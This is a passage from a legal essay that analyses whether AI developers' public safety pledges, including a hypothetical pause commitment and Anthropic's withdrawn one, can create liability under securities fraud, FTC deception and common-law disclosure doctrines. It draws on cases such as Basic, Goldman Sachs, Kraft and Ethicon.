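Management's expectations also affect materiality. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude. Suppose a developer pledges to pause if its safeguards fall behind, which has a 20 percent chance of happening, and a pause would cost it $10 billion. An investor who thinks the pledge is firm would put its expected cost at $2 billion. If management is 90 percent likely to drop the pledge before pausing, the expected cost is only $200 million, so the investor's estimate is off by $1.8 billion. If that likelihood is 5 percent, the error is $100 million. These figures are invented and leave out the value of any customers or employees the pledge attracts, but they show why a remote possibility of revision may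 be immaterial when a likely one is not.

Under Rule 10b-5, proof of what management expected could establish both that the statement was misleading and that the company knew it. Section 11 does not require the investor to prove intent, but anyone who claims that a commitment was insincere must still prove what management really thought. An investor can avoid this by arguing that the developer left out facts about the basis for the commitment, such as the internal analysis of what a pause would cost. The date also matters because executives who were sincere when they published a pledge may change their minds later. Whether they must then disclose the change is a separate question.

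### Aspirations and concrete statements

A developer would often first argue that its statement was too vague or idealistic for any investor to rely on. Courts have accepted this argument for corporate codes of conduct. Hewlett-Packard rewrote its code after a 2006 scandal over how its investigators had obtained people's phone records, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's ethical standards. In 2010 he resigned after an investigation found that he had broken the code, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued.

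In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It considered a corporate code of ethics "inherently aspirational" because such a code describes how people at the company should behave and does not claim that everyone always will. The court also noted that SEC rules effectively require companies to publish one. If every violation made the code a fraud, almost any misconduct could lead to a securities case.

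The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took a similar view in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules and would keep devoting significant resources to compliance. Regulators later barred the company from selling new Medicare plans because of serious violations. The court called the statements in Cigna's code of ethics a textbook example of puffery. It considered the company's statements about compliance generic too, especially because Cigna had made them while stressing how complicated the rules were.

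Cigna's investors had compared their case to an earlier one about JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar's prospectus described its pollution-reducing equipment and the teams that monitored it around the clock, but did not disclose that the equipment was then failing to prevent serious pollution. The Second Circuit allowed that case to proceed in 2014 because an investor could reasonably infer from these details that the company's precautions were working.

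On this scale, "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" belongs with the codes of conduct. The sample pledge is much closer to JinkoSolar's description, since it specifies an action the developer will not take and the safeguards that must come first. "We are committed to pausing if safeguards lag" falls between the two. It describes a definite action, but a court might find "lag" too vague. A developer would also argue that companies use "committed" about all sorts of ideals.

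The comparison with codes of conduct has limits. Hewlett-Packard's investors complained that one man had broken the company's rules, and everyone knows that employees sometimes do. A safety pledge is a company's promise about a decision that only its leaders can make. Readers therefore have less reason to discount it as an ideal that some people will fail to meet, though they may discount it because the leaders could change their minds.

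### Warnings and the safe harbor

Companies also defend themselves by pointing to their warnings. Under a judge-made doctrine, a forecast might not be misleading if it came with specific cautions about what could go wrong. A general remark that the future is uncertain gives little protection. A developer that writes "We may revise this policy if a competitor releases a comparable model without safeguards" informs investors better, and protects itself better, than one that writes "Our plans may change."

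Congress added a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995. Such statements include a company's plans and objectives for its future operations, so a promise about when it will pause training could qualify. The safe harbor protects a company from private lawsuits if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautions. It also protects the company if the investor cannot prove that the people responsible actually knew the statement was false or misleading, which is harder than proving recklessness.

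Because the law joins these conditions with "or", appeals courts have held that adequate cautions can protect a forecast even if the company did not believe it. This seems to let a listed developer with well-written warnings publish a pledge it expects to drop, but an investor could respond with two arguments. First, the safe harbor does not cover statements of present fact, and "we are committed" arguably describes what management intends now. Second, a caution is not meaningful if it hides something the company already knows. Courts have not settled how these arguments apply to a safety pledge.

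Developers cannot use the safe harbor for most pledges made to date. It applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore could not use it for the pledges it made between 2023 and its offering, or for its prospectus. OpenAI cannot use it now and will not be able to use it for the prospectus it issues when it goes public. Both can still rely on the doctrine that judges developed.

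Anthropic announced its training delay, with a conditional promise to extend the pause, on November 30, twelve days after its registration statement took effect, so the announcement could qualify for the safe harbor if it met the other conditions. An investor might try to argue that it was still connected with the offering, because Anthropic had given its underwriters 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares.

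A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data about its users. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned investors that improper access to user data could harm its business. In 2018 the press revealed the scale of the misuse, and shareholders then sued.

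In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed the claims about these warnings to proceed. It held that Facebook could not present improper access as purely hypothetical when it knew that such access had occurred, even if the damage to its business had not yet appeared. One judge dissented from this part because he read the warning as a statement about harm to the business, which was only a possibility at that time. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling stands in the western states, including California.

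A developer's annual report might warn, "We may revise our safety commitments, which could harm our reputation." If the board approved a revision the week before and has not announced it, the developer has made much the same mistake as Facebook. If management has only discussed a revision, the word "may" is accurate, though an investor could still ask whether the warning gives a fair idea of how likely the change is. Anthropic's promise to pause did not raise this particular problem, because Anthropic had publicly dropped it long before publishing its prospectus.

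### Share prices as evidence of belief

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that they relied on the misleading statement, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in its account of a case against Goldman Sachs. If thousands of investors each had to prove that they had read page 2 of a safety framework, they could hardly sue together. *Basic v. Levinson* lets a court presume that people who traded at the market price relied on the company's public statements, because in an efficient market that price reflects what the public knows about the company.

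The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement had no effect on the share price. The price thus serves as evidence of how investors reacted to the statement. Economists usually measure the effect with an event study. They estimate how the shares would have moved on the day of the news, given how the market and the industry moved, and attribute the rest of the change to the company's news. The method works badly if the company announces several things at once.

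Often the price does not rise when a company makes the statement. The shareholders who sued Goldman argued that its repeated generic statements about conflicts of interest had kept an artificially high share price from falling until the truth came out, according to Midpage's *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System*. Goldman had told investors, for example, that "Our clients' interests always come first." In April 2010 the SEC accused the bank of selling a mortgage-linked investment without telling buyers that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman's shares fell about 13 percent on the day of the accusation.

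When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2021, the justices held that a statement's generic nature is often important evidence that it did not affect the share price. They also held that the company must prove the lack of effect, as SCOTUSblog's *Goldman Sachs Group Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* notes. The Court reasoned that a fall in the share price is weaker evidence that an earlier statement had affected it if the statement was general and the later news was specific. Investors may have been reacting to the accusation itself, which would have hurt Goldman whatever it had written about its principles.

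After the case returned to the lower courts, the Second Circuit set aside the order that had allowed the shareholders to sue as a class (*Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc.*, 2021). The trial judge approved the class again, but in 2023 the Second Circuit reversed that decision and ended the class action, thirteen years after the shares had fallen. It found too wide a gap between Goldman's general statements and the specific news. It also thought a court should ask what the share price would have been if Goldman had told the truth in equally general terms.

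A specific safety pledge would do better on the first point. If a developer promises not to train a more capable model without certain safeguards, news that it has withdrawn the promise corrects exactly what it said. A fall in the share price would be reasonable evidence that investors had believed the promise and valued it. But if a developer had only called itself responsible and its shares fell after a dangerous incident, it could argue, as Goldman did, that investors were reacting to the incident.

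It is much harder to show that investors misunderstood how easily the developer could revise the pledge. The useful comparison is between the actual share price and the price investors would have paid if the developer had said at the outset, "Our current policy, which the board may change, is not to train a more capable model until these safeguards are in place." Nobody observed that second price, and it might have been exactly the same. A fall in the share price on the day the developer drops the pledge doesn't settle the question, because investors who always knew the developer could drop it would also react to learning that it had.

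The price might also rise, because shareholders who expected a costly pause could welcome its removal, as in the example of the $10 billion pause. Buyers who had believed the promise would then have gained from their mistake and would have no loss to sue over. Instead, people who sold earlier, at a price that the promise had held down, would have the financial complaint.

No such evidence exists for Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company's shares were not publicly traded when it withdrew the promise in February 2026. The prices that private investors paid are a poor substitute, because those investors trade rarely and negotiate over many things at once. They also cannot easily use the presumption from *Basic*, which assumes an efficient market, so each would have to show that the pledge influenced their decision to buy or sell, perhaps with a memo or email from the time.

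## When a speaker must correct a misunderstanding it learns of

A developer may put a revision clause beside its pledge and later learn that newspapers and customers describe the pledge as permanent. Or readers may understand the pledge correctly until the developer's plans change. If the original statement was adequate, the developer can be at fault only for what it did or failed to do afterward.

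### Customers, recruits and section 551

Under the common law, which judges have built up case by case, people negotiating a deal may generally keep what they know to themselves. Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, lists exceptions. Before a business transaction is complete, each party must take reasonable care to disclose whatever it knows is necessary to keep its own partial or ambiguous statements from misleading the other. It must also disclose anything it learns that makes its earlier, true statements misleading. Finally, it must disclose a basic fact if it knows the other party is about to go ahead under a mistake about that fact and would reasonably expect to be told.

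In *In re Wayport* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery held a share buyer liable for fraud because it failed to correct an earlier assurance after learning new information. Brett Stewart was selling shares in Wayport, a Wi-Fi company, to two of its other investors. One of them, Trellis, truthfully told him it knew of no "bluebirds of happiness" at the company. Wayport then sold some patents to Cisco for $9.5 million. Trellis learned of the patent sale but let its assurance stand. Stewart did not know about the patent sale when he sold another 100,000 shares for $2.50 each in September 2007, as the law firm Gibbons recounts in *Delaware Court of Chancery Decides in Connection with Failure to Disclose*. The other buyer, which had given no such assurance, was not liable.

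Trellis knew who was relying on it and could have told him before he sold. A company that publishes a statement usually cannot tell who has misunderstood it or what they are about to do, which is why section 551 covers only the parties to a transaction. A Texas Court of Appeals also limited the duty in time. It held that any such duty arises before the parties complete the deal, and it agreed with a trial judge who had set aside a jury's finding of fraud by omission against a salesman. The Texas Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected section 551, according to a summary of the case on JD Supra.

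A chatbot subscription renews every month, so a customer could argue that each renewal is a new transaction and that the duty to correct a misunderstanding never lapses. The customer would still have to prove that the developer knew of the mistake. A hospital that explained its reasons for buying while negotiating a contract could prove that far more easily than one of several million subscribers.

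The common law may also help a researcher who takes a job because of a pledge, whom consumer and securities law leave out. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court let an executive sue a company for promissory fraud because it had allegedly persuaded him to leave New York by promising him secure employment it did not intend to provide. As in securities law, a promise the speaker does not intend to keep misrepresents the speaker's state of mind.

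Breaking a promise does not prove promissory fraud, because the speaker may have meant to keep it and later changed their mind. A developer that published its pledge sincerely and lost interest two years later has not committed promissory fraud against the people it hired in between. It may have committed it against a recruit if it used the pledge to persuade them to join after it had decided to drop the pledge.

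### Correcting and updating

Securities law has two duties that courts often confuse. The duty to correct applies when a company discovers that a statement was wrong when it was made. The duty to update, where courts recognize it, applies when later events make an accurate statement misleading. Suppose a developer writes that only a unanimous board can revise its pledge. If it discovers that it misread its own bylaws, it must correct the statement. If the statement was accurate but the board changes the bylaws a year later, any duty would be a duty to update.

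Polaroid launched Polavision, an instant movie camera, in 1978, and sales fell far short of its forecasts. In November it told shareholders that its earnings reflected "substantial expenses associated with Polavision". By mid-November it had told its Austrian manufacturer to halt production, and it asked the manufacturer to keep the cutback secret. When Polaroid revealed more in February 1979, its shares fell by about 20 percent. A jury found for the investors who sued, but in *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation* (1990) the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ordered judgment for the company.

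The court reasoned that the sentence about expenses was true in November and remained true. It thought a duty to correct was obvious. It was more guarded about a duty to update, but allowed that in "special circumstances" a statement might have a "forward intent" that people could be expected to rely on, and might then need further disclosure if things changed.

The investors had also alleged that Polaroid knew research firms were forecasting its earnings from false assumptions. A developer that learns the public has misread its pledge is in a similar position. The First Circuit held that such knowledge did not oblige Polaroid to speak unless its own statements were misleading. One judge dissented, partly because he thought lawyers could always draft something literally accurate. He inferred from the request for secrecy that Polaroid had not really disclosed its problems.

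The Seventh Circuit went further in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company, Inc* (1995). Cummins had made optimistic predictions while, according to a shareholder, the cost of repairing its redesigned engines was rising. The court accepted the duty to correct but rejected a duty to update predictions. Under Rule 10b-5, courts judge a statement by the circumstances in which the company made it, so the court thought later events could not turn an honest prediction into fraud. A prediction could create liability only if the company made it in bad faith or without a reasonable basis.

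In a footnote, the *Stransky* court expressed no opinion on "statements of intent to take a certain action". A safety pledge is such a statement, so the case does not settle whether a developer must update one.

The case most like a pledge comes from the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. In December 1984, a partnership led by the oilman T. Boone Pickens tried to take over Phillips Petroleum. It announced that it would not sell its shares back to the company unless every shareholder got equal terms, and Pickens repeated this on national television. Less than three weeks later, the partnership agreed to sell for $53 a share in cash, while other shareholders were to get a mix of debt and stock. On the next trading day, Phillips shares fell by more than $9, to about $45.

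The Third Circuit held in *In re Phillips Petroleum Securities Litigation* (1989) that a statement of intent need only be true when the speaker makes it, but that the speaker must give timely notice if the intent changes. The partnership's notice was timely because it announced the deal on Sunday night, and there was no evidence that it had changed its mind before the market closed for the weekend. The court still let the investors' fraud claim proceed. A jury could find that the partnership had never meant its promise, or that the promise was reckless because it was unequivocal and allowed for no change in circumstances. The sample pledge does have a revision clause, which would help the developer to the extent that readers noticed it.

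A softer statement can also expose a company to a lawsuit. Quaker Oats had published a "guideline" that its debt would stay in the upper-60 percent range of its total capital. In 1994, while pursuing the drinks company Snapple, it reported that its debt was in line with the guideline. It then bought Snapple with $1.7 billion of borrowed money, which raised the figure to about 80 percent, and its shares fell by about 10 percent. The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought no reasonable investor would take a guideline as an absolute limit, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats Company* (1997). It described the issue as whether a company has a duty to update such figures, "or at least not to repeat" them. A duty not to repeat a pledge is much lighter than a duty to announce every doubt about it, though a pledge that stays on a website is arguably repeated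 to each new visitor.

Courts remain divided over the duty to update. *Updating the Duty to Update* (Pyun, 2021) found that the Second and Third Circuits recognize a narrow duty, usually for definite, forward-looking statements that remain "alive" in investors' minds. The Seventh Circuit rejects the duty, and its later opinions do so in broader terms than *Stransky*. Other courts have avoided the issue. The Ninth Circuit required a drug company to disclose that new trial results had undercut the good ones it had announced, but lawyers disagree about whether the ruling applied a duty to correct or a duty to update. Even courts that accept the duty to update have rarely held anyone liable under it.

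Offering documents for new shares are a special case. In *Sodha v. Golubowski* (2025), a case about the trading app Robinhood, the Ninth Circuit required a company to disclose important later information that made an earlier statement in those documents misleading. A developer going public in California would therefore have less freedom to leave an outdated pledge in its prospectus than on its website.

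### Employees, journalists and analysts

A company generally answers for what its employees say within their authority. This includes apparent authority, where the company's own conduct leads a listener to reasonably believe that the employee speaks for it. The Third Circuit treated Pickens's television interview as a statement that might need amending because he was representing the partnership. An engineer chatting at a party is at the other extreme. Employees who told Oliver Habryka that Anthropic's policy was binding were in between, and much would depend on their jobs and whether the company had sent them to explain the policy. A disclaimer like the one on Evan Hubinger's forum profile makes apparent authority harder to prove, but it protects the company less if a manager asks staff to answer critics online.

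A company may have to correct a representative's false statement even if it stops discussing the subject. In 2000 the SEC brought a case against a German company that had denied it was negotiating a merger and then, some weeks later, switched to "no comment". Paul, Weiss notes that the agency relied on cases requiring companies to correct their representatives' statements. A developer would be in a similar position if its policy chief told a conference that a revisable pledge "can't be changed" and the developer then declined to discuss the subject.

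Pyun explains that companies ordinarily have no duty to correct what outsiders say about them unless they bear some responsibility for it. A company can become responsible by helping to write a report or by adopting it as its own. In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980), a tobacco company had read analysts' draft reports and corrected factual errors but avoided commenting on their earnings forecasts. The Second Circuit decided that the company was not involved enough to be responsible for the forecasts, and warned that a company that goes further may have to choose between approving a misleading report and revealing confidential information.

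Presstek, a maker of printing technology, did go further. In a 1997 case, the SEC said the company had edited an analyst's draft but left in a forecast it had reason to doubt, and had sent investors copies of an overoptimistic newsletter. By the same reasoning, a developer need not write to every newspaper that calls its pledge ironclad, but it becomes responsible for that description if it suggests the word to the reporter or quotes the article on its subscription page.

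### The sample pledge from publication to withdrawal

Suppose the developer of the sample pledge is a listed company that sells subscriptions. It publishes the pledge on March 1, 2027, and intends to keep it, so there is no promissory fraud. The ordinary rules on half-truths determine whether the revision clause is prominent enough.

On June 14, a newspaper reports that the developer "can never" train a stronger model without the safeguards, and the developer's policy chief reads the article. The developer has no general duty to correct the article, but it does have reason to reread the pledge. If the misreading is reasonable, the pledge may have been misleading all along, and the developer now has grounds to correct it. That week a hospital group writes that it is about to sign a three-year contract because the pledge is permanent. Section 551 probably requires the developer to mention the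 revision clause before the hospital group signs, though a court might expect a large buyer to have read the policy. Answering the hospital group does not oblige the developer to write to everyone else.

Suppose that on February 7, 2028, a senior employee proposes deleting the pledge. Nobody with the power to decide has agreed, and the proposal could take a long time to succeed, as Holden Karnofsky's did at Anthropic. Most courts would not require the company to announce the proposal. In *Weston Family Partnership v. Twitter* (2022), for instance, the Ninth Circuit held that Twitter did not have to give investors real-time updates on the progress of an advertising product. The Second Circuit is a little stricter, and has held that a company that announces a goal and how it will reach it may have to disclose an alternative that is under "active and serious consideration". An investor there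 could argue that the company had to disclose the proposal once the board began to study a draft without the pledge.

A duty to announce proposals like this one would discourage pledges, because a developer that had made a pledge would have to publish each doubt about it, while other developers could debate their plans in private. Employees might stop putting their doubts in writing. An announcement could also mislead readers into giving up on a pledge that the board was about to reaffirm. In *Burlington Coat Factory*, the Third Circuit similarly predicted that companies would publish far fewer earnings forecasts if each one created a duty of continuous disclosure.

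The objection is strong against a duty to correct that begins with the first memo, but weaker against one that begins with a decision, because the developer then has a single definite fact to report. The objection also doesn't excuse new assurances made before the decision. If the chief executive tells an interviewer in May that the company "would never" drop the pledge, while privately supporting the proposal, that is a new misleading statement and not a failure to update the old one.

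On September 4, the board votes to delete the pledge, effective October 2. The opening sentence remains official policy for another four weeks but no longer describes what the developer intends to do. The case for speaking is strongest here. The Third Circuit would require timely notice to investors, section 551 would cover customers negotiating contracts that month, and the FTC could object if the developer kept using the sentence to sell subscriptions. Like Facebook's warning about user data, the revision clause presents something that has already happened as a possibility, so it doesn't solve the problem. The Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim against the toymaker Funko in February 2026, as Davis Polk reports in *Ninth Circuit Issues Split Decision Under Exchange Act*.

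How quickly the developer must correct the misunderstanding depends on the circumstances. It could easily defend taking a few days to prepare an accurate announcement, but four weeks would be harder to defend, especially if it sold shares or signed large contracts in that time.

The developer publishes the new policy on October 2 and states plainly that it no longer promises to stop training. This gives investors and customers the notice they were owed, but it will not reach everyone who remembers the old promise.

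### Corrective advertising

The FTC can order a company to use its future advertising to correct a false belief that outlasts the claim that created it. In the leading case, Warner-Lambert had falsely advertised Listerine mouthwash for more than fifty years as a way to prevent colds and sore throats or make them milder. In 1975 the FTC ordered the company to stop and to include a correction in its next $10 million of Listerine advertising.

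The federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the order in *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977). It approved a two-part test: whether the advertisements had played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief, and whether that belief would linger after the advertisements stopped. The FTC had relied on market surveys of what consumers remembered and believed, expert testimony about how long such beliefs last, and the length of the campaign. The court struck out the opening words of the correction, "Contrary to prior advertising", because it thought they would only humiliate the company.

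The same court upheld a similar order in *Novartis v. FTC* (2000). For eight years the makers of Doan's pills had implied, without evidence, that the pills relieved back pain better than other painkillers. The FTC had the company's consumer research, tests of how people understood the advertisements, and a survey showing that many people still believed the claim after the campaign ended. It did not need to show that the advertisements were the only source of that belief.

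Before issuing an order about a safety pledge, the FTC would have to prove that the developer had deceived people. If the sample pledge was adequate and the developer withdrew it promptly, the FTC could not demand corrections merely because some customers still believed in it. If the developer had kept selling subscriptions with the pledge after September 4, the FTC would have a better case, but four weeks of misleading sales are very different from fifty years of advertising. The FTC would probably need a survey taken well after October 2, showing that customers still thought the promise was in force and that the developer's own marketing had helped convince them.

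## Proof from the statement itself and from company records

The FTC can find a statement deceptive without asking any consumers about it, although it needs evidence of what people still believe before it can order corrective advertising. In a facial analysis, commissioners or a judge read the statement and decide what message a reasonable audience would take from it. They often check their reading against the company's files.

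### Reading the cheese advertisements

In the early 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices, which rivals advertised as equally nutritious. It responded with a campaign about the five ounces of milk it used to make each slice of Kraft Singles. In one advertisement a mother considered skimping on her daughter, then remembered that imitation slices "use hardly any milk" while Kraft "has five ounces per slice". She concluded, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow."

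The FTC accused Kraft of falsely implying that a slice of its cheese had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more than most imitation slices. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium, and most imitation slices had roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

The commissioners found both claims by close reading. For the first, they pointed to the word "has", the repetition of the exact amount, the picture of milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark, and the word "so", which tied the milk to the calcium. For the second, they pointed to the words "hardly any" and "but", and to the nearly empty glass shown while the mother mentioned imitation slices. In another advertisement, about a school photograph, an administrative judge had found both claims, but the commissioners found only the first because Kraft had not compared its cheese with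 anything.

Kraft argued on appeal that the FTC should have to produce outside evidence, such as a survey, for every implied claim. It said people infer different things from the same words, depending on their education and experience of the product. It argued that five commissioners with little background in advertising could not know what the public would infer, especially after reading a complaint that listed the claims they were looking for. Kraft added that courts usually require surveys for implied claims when competitors sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on false advertising.

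The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992). The court reasoned that implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and that common sense and experience are enough to identify the obvious ones. The FTC may therefore rely on its own reading if a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement", but may not go on "a fishing expedition" for claims that hardly anyone would notice.

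The FTC took the same position in its 2013 decision against POM Wonderful, which had advertised its pomegranate products as proven to treat or prevent diseases. According to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's (2013) summary, the agency did not need consumer evidence even for an implied claim, if the claim was reasonably clear. POM objected to this on appeal, but in *POM Wonderful LLC v. FTC* (2015) the D.C. Circuit let stand the FTC's conclusions about many of the advertisements.

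### A check in the mail and a satellite flyer

A tribunal can also find a deceptive impression when every word in the small print is accurate. Around 1999, a group of internet companies mailed about 4.4 million checks, usually for $3.50, to people and small businesses. Each check was attached to what looked like an invoice. The companies disclosed in small print on the back that anyone who cashed the check was agreeing to pay $19.95 or $29.95 a month for internet access. At least 225,000 recipients cashed the check, and fewer than 1 percent of them ever logged on.

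In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a mailing that included a check was so clearly deceptive that the question did not need a trial. The front of the check looked like a refund and did not suggest a sale. One of the companies involved had commissioned a study in which 88 percent of the people who read the small print understood it. The court said this showed only that people could understand the disclosure once someone drew their attention to it.

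The FTC failed with a similar argument against DirecTV, a satellite television company. It alleged that DirecTV had promoted a low introductory price without adequately disclosing that the price lasted 12 months, that customers had to commit for 24, and that leaving early cost $20 for each remaining month. The agency sought $3.95 billion for customers.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. DIRECTV, Inc.* (2018), a federal judge in California ruled against the FTC on the print, television and banner advertisements before DirecTV had presented its defense. He examined a one-page flyer headed "Best Offer Ever", which the FTC's survey expert had chosen to test. DirecTV had printed the 24-month requirement in bold below the prices and again farther down, and the cancellation fee in bold capitals at the bottom. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader would understand these terms, partly because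 customers typically take 45 to 90 days to choose a satellite package. Readers of the flyer could see that it was an offer with conditions, unlike the people who cashed the $3.50 check without knowing that anyone was selling them anything.

Showing that the flyer was misleading would not have been enough, because the FTC was challenging more than 40,000 advertisements from an eight-year period and its experts had discussed only three in detail. Some of the others were for offers that required no commitment, and some listed the terms directly under each price. The judge expected the FTC to explain why its reading of a few advertisements applied to the rest, though he did not expect it to submit every one. He also thought the FTC had never clearly identified the false impression it was complaining about.

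The judge was less sure about DirecTV's website, where customers had to click links or hover over small icons to see some important terms. He postponed ruling on the website, and the FTC dropped the remaining claims in October 2018, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2018). The case therefore gives little guidance to a developer that announces a pledge on one page and links to the revision clause on another.

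### What company records add

A company's internal records can show what the company was trying to convey with a statement, what it learned about how people understood the statement, and how it responded. The records cannot change what the statement conveys, because readers never see them.

Before the campaign began, the ABC television network asked Kraft to substantiate its claims about milk and calcium, and Kraft's advertising agency advised it to do the same. A consumer group later warned that the advertisements might be deceptive. An executive still recommended keeping the wording because sales were growing for the first time in four years, largely thanks to the advertisements. The FTC inferred that Kraft believed the calcium message was selling cheese, which was evidence that the message was material.

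Kraft replied with a survey in which only 1.7 percent of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the lost calcium. Kraft argued that the FTC had to show the exaggeration affected buyers' choices, not merely that buyers cared about calcium. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, because the FTC could infer that a 30 percent exaggeration would matter to people who cared about calcium. A critic of a safety pledge could make a similar inference from evidence that customers valued the promise. But nobody can calculate by what percentage a revision clause weakens a promise, as one could for Kraft's exaggeration.

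Complaints and internal research are useful only if they concern the misunderstanding at issue in the case. When the owners of Cyberspace.com tried to sell one of their companies, they told prospective buyers that some customers were signing up without realizing it, which came close to admitting the FTC's case. DirecTV's files helped the FTC much less. A consultants' study seemed to show that a third of customers felt misled when they signed up, but it covered only their first 90 days. The main complaint in that period was about the first month's bill, because mail-in rebates often arrived too late to reduce it. Calls to customer service rose when the free channels and introductory prices ended, but the FTC's expert had not established why people were calling. The judge regarded DirecTV's project to identify customers' "pain points" as a sincere effort to improve its service.

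The LessWrong comment warned that Anthropic had given readers too firm an impression of its promise to pause. That is the misunderstanding in dispute, so the comment is relevant evidence by this standard, but it comes from only one reader. A hundred customer emails asking whether a pledge was permanent would be stronger evidence, especially if the developer had prepared a standard reply.

Deception does not require intent to mislead, but evidence that a company intended to convey a message can help prove that its advertising conveys it, since companies are usually fairly good at getting across what they pay to advertise. The FTC also presumes that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. If a marketing plan included instructions to make the sample pledge sound permanent, the FTC would therefore presume that the implied claim of permanence was material, which it would not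 do based on the pledge's wording alone.

What executives knew can also make them personally liable. A billing manager had told Ian Eisenberg, one of the owners of Cyberspace.com, that many customers "didn't know they were customers". The court held him personally liable because he controlled the companies and knew the relevant facts, or was at least reckless about them.

However, a developer's intent cannot give a statement a meaning that readers would not find in it. Suppose its marketing chief hopes people will think a pledge is irrevocable, but the page begins, "We may withdraw this promise at any time." Evidence of that hope would embarrass the developer in court, but it would prove very little about what readers understood.

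### Doctors, patients and pelvic mesh

Because a safety framework is a technical document, the best comparison may be a case about instructions for surgeons. Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold mesh implants for treating incontinence and sagging pelvic organs. California sued in 2016, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks from doctors and patients. After a nine-week trial, the judge imposed almost $344 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each violation. He counted each leaflet as a violation, along with visits to the company's website.

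In *The People v. Johnson & Johnson et al* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of this. It described the challenged text as the primary evidence of whether people were likely to be deceived, and held that judges should read a text as its intended audience would. The audience for the leaflets packed with the implants was doctors.

Ethicon argued that doctors already knew the risks. The court agreed that their knowledge mattered, but found enough evidence that many did not know the risks. Many had trained before the products existed, and there were few good studies of complications. Ethicon had told its own sales staff that doctors were too busy to keep up with new research. One of its medical directors testified that a surgeon should be able to rely on the leaflet alone.

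The court found further evidence of deception in Ethicon's later leaflets, which warned that certain complications might not go away but did not give the same warning about others that could also be permanent. Ethicon also warned that surgeons might need to remove the mesh, which implied that removal was possible when it sometimes was not. An incomplete list of risks can therefore mislead an expert about the risks it omits.

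Internal records supported this reading. In some leaflets, Ethicon described irritation and the body's reaction to the mesh as "transitory". Meng Chen, an associate medical director, wrote to colleagues that what patients were experiencing was "not 'transitory' at all", but Ethicon did not make the change she suggested. According to the San Diego County Superior Court's *Statement of Decision*, the company also planned how to get doctors to use phrases such as "minimally invasive" because they were "optimally suited to convincing patients".

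The trial judge also penalized thousands of sales conversations. He inferred that Ethicon's representatives had repeated its misleading messages because the company had trained them to deliver the same messages across the country. The California Court of Appeal struck out almost $42 million in penalties for conversations and events because nobody had shown what the representatives said. The remaining $302 million became final when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

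### A framework, an announcement and an interview

Suppose the developer of the sample pledge publishes the full framework, with the revision clause about twenty pages after the promise. It also posts a short announcement that quotes the opening sentence and links to the framework, and its chief executive repeats the sentence in interviews. The developer will want a judge to read all of this together, because the framework includes the clause. But many customers will see only the announcement, and a prosecutor can challenge the announcement alone. In the Cyberspace.com case, small print on the back of the same piece of paper was not enough to prevent a finding of deception.

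The main readers of the full framework are probably researchers, officials and other specialists. They expect a long policy to include conditions, much as readers of the satellite flyer did, and they are more likely than customers to reach the governance section. The mesh case does not help a critic much here, because Ethicon left important risks out of its leaflets altogether, while the developer included the clause.

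The critic would have a better argument if the developer had described some ways the pledge might change and left out others. In 2023, Anthropic gave one example of a substantial loosening, which involved an extreme emergency. The mesh case suggests that a partial list can mislead even experts, but Anthropic never said that its example was the only possibility.

An ordinary customer reading the announcement sees no revision clause on the page. A judge could analyze the sentence word by word, as the FTC analyzed the cheese advertisement. The critic would then have to decide exactly which false claim to allege, since leaving it undefined would be risky after the DirecTV case. A customer could more easily infer "We will not drop this pledge just because the safeguards turn out to be slow or expensive" from one sentence than "Nobody can ever change this pledge", and the narrower claim is enough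 for the complaint.

The developer's web statistics could be valuable evidence. If only 2 percent of the people who read the announcement followed the link to the document, the developer could hardly argue that the clause had corrected the impression left by the opening sentence. A high figure would help the developer, though people who opened the document may not have read as far as the clause on page 21.

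Anyone can check what the chief executive said in published interviews, so they avoid the problem of proving what was said in Ethicon's sales conversations. But the wording may vary between interviews. "We've promised to stop" conveys something different from "Our policy right now is to stop", and a critic who treats three years of interviews as a single message will face the same difficulty the FTC did with 40,000 advertisements. Approved talking points would help show that the message was consistent. Private assurances, like those Oliver Habryka says he received from Anthropic employees, are harder to prove, but a witness who remembers a conversation still provides more evidence than California had about Ethicon's sales conversations.

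### Whether judges can read for the public

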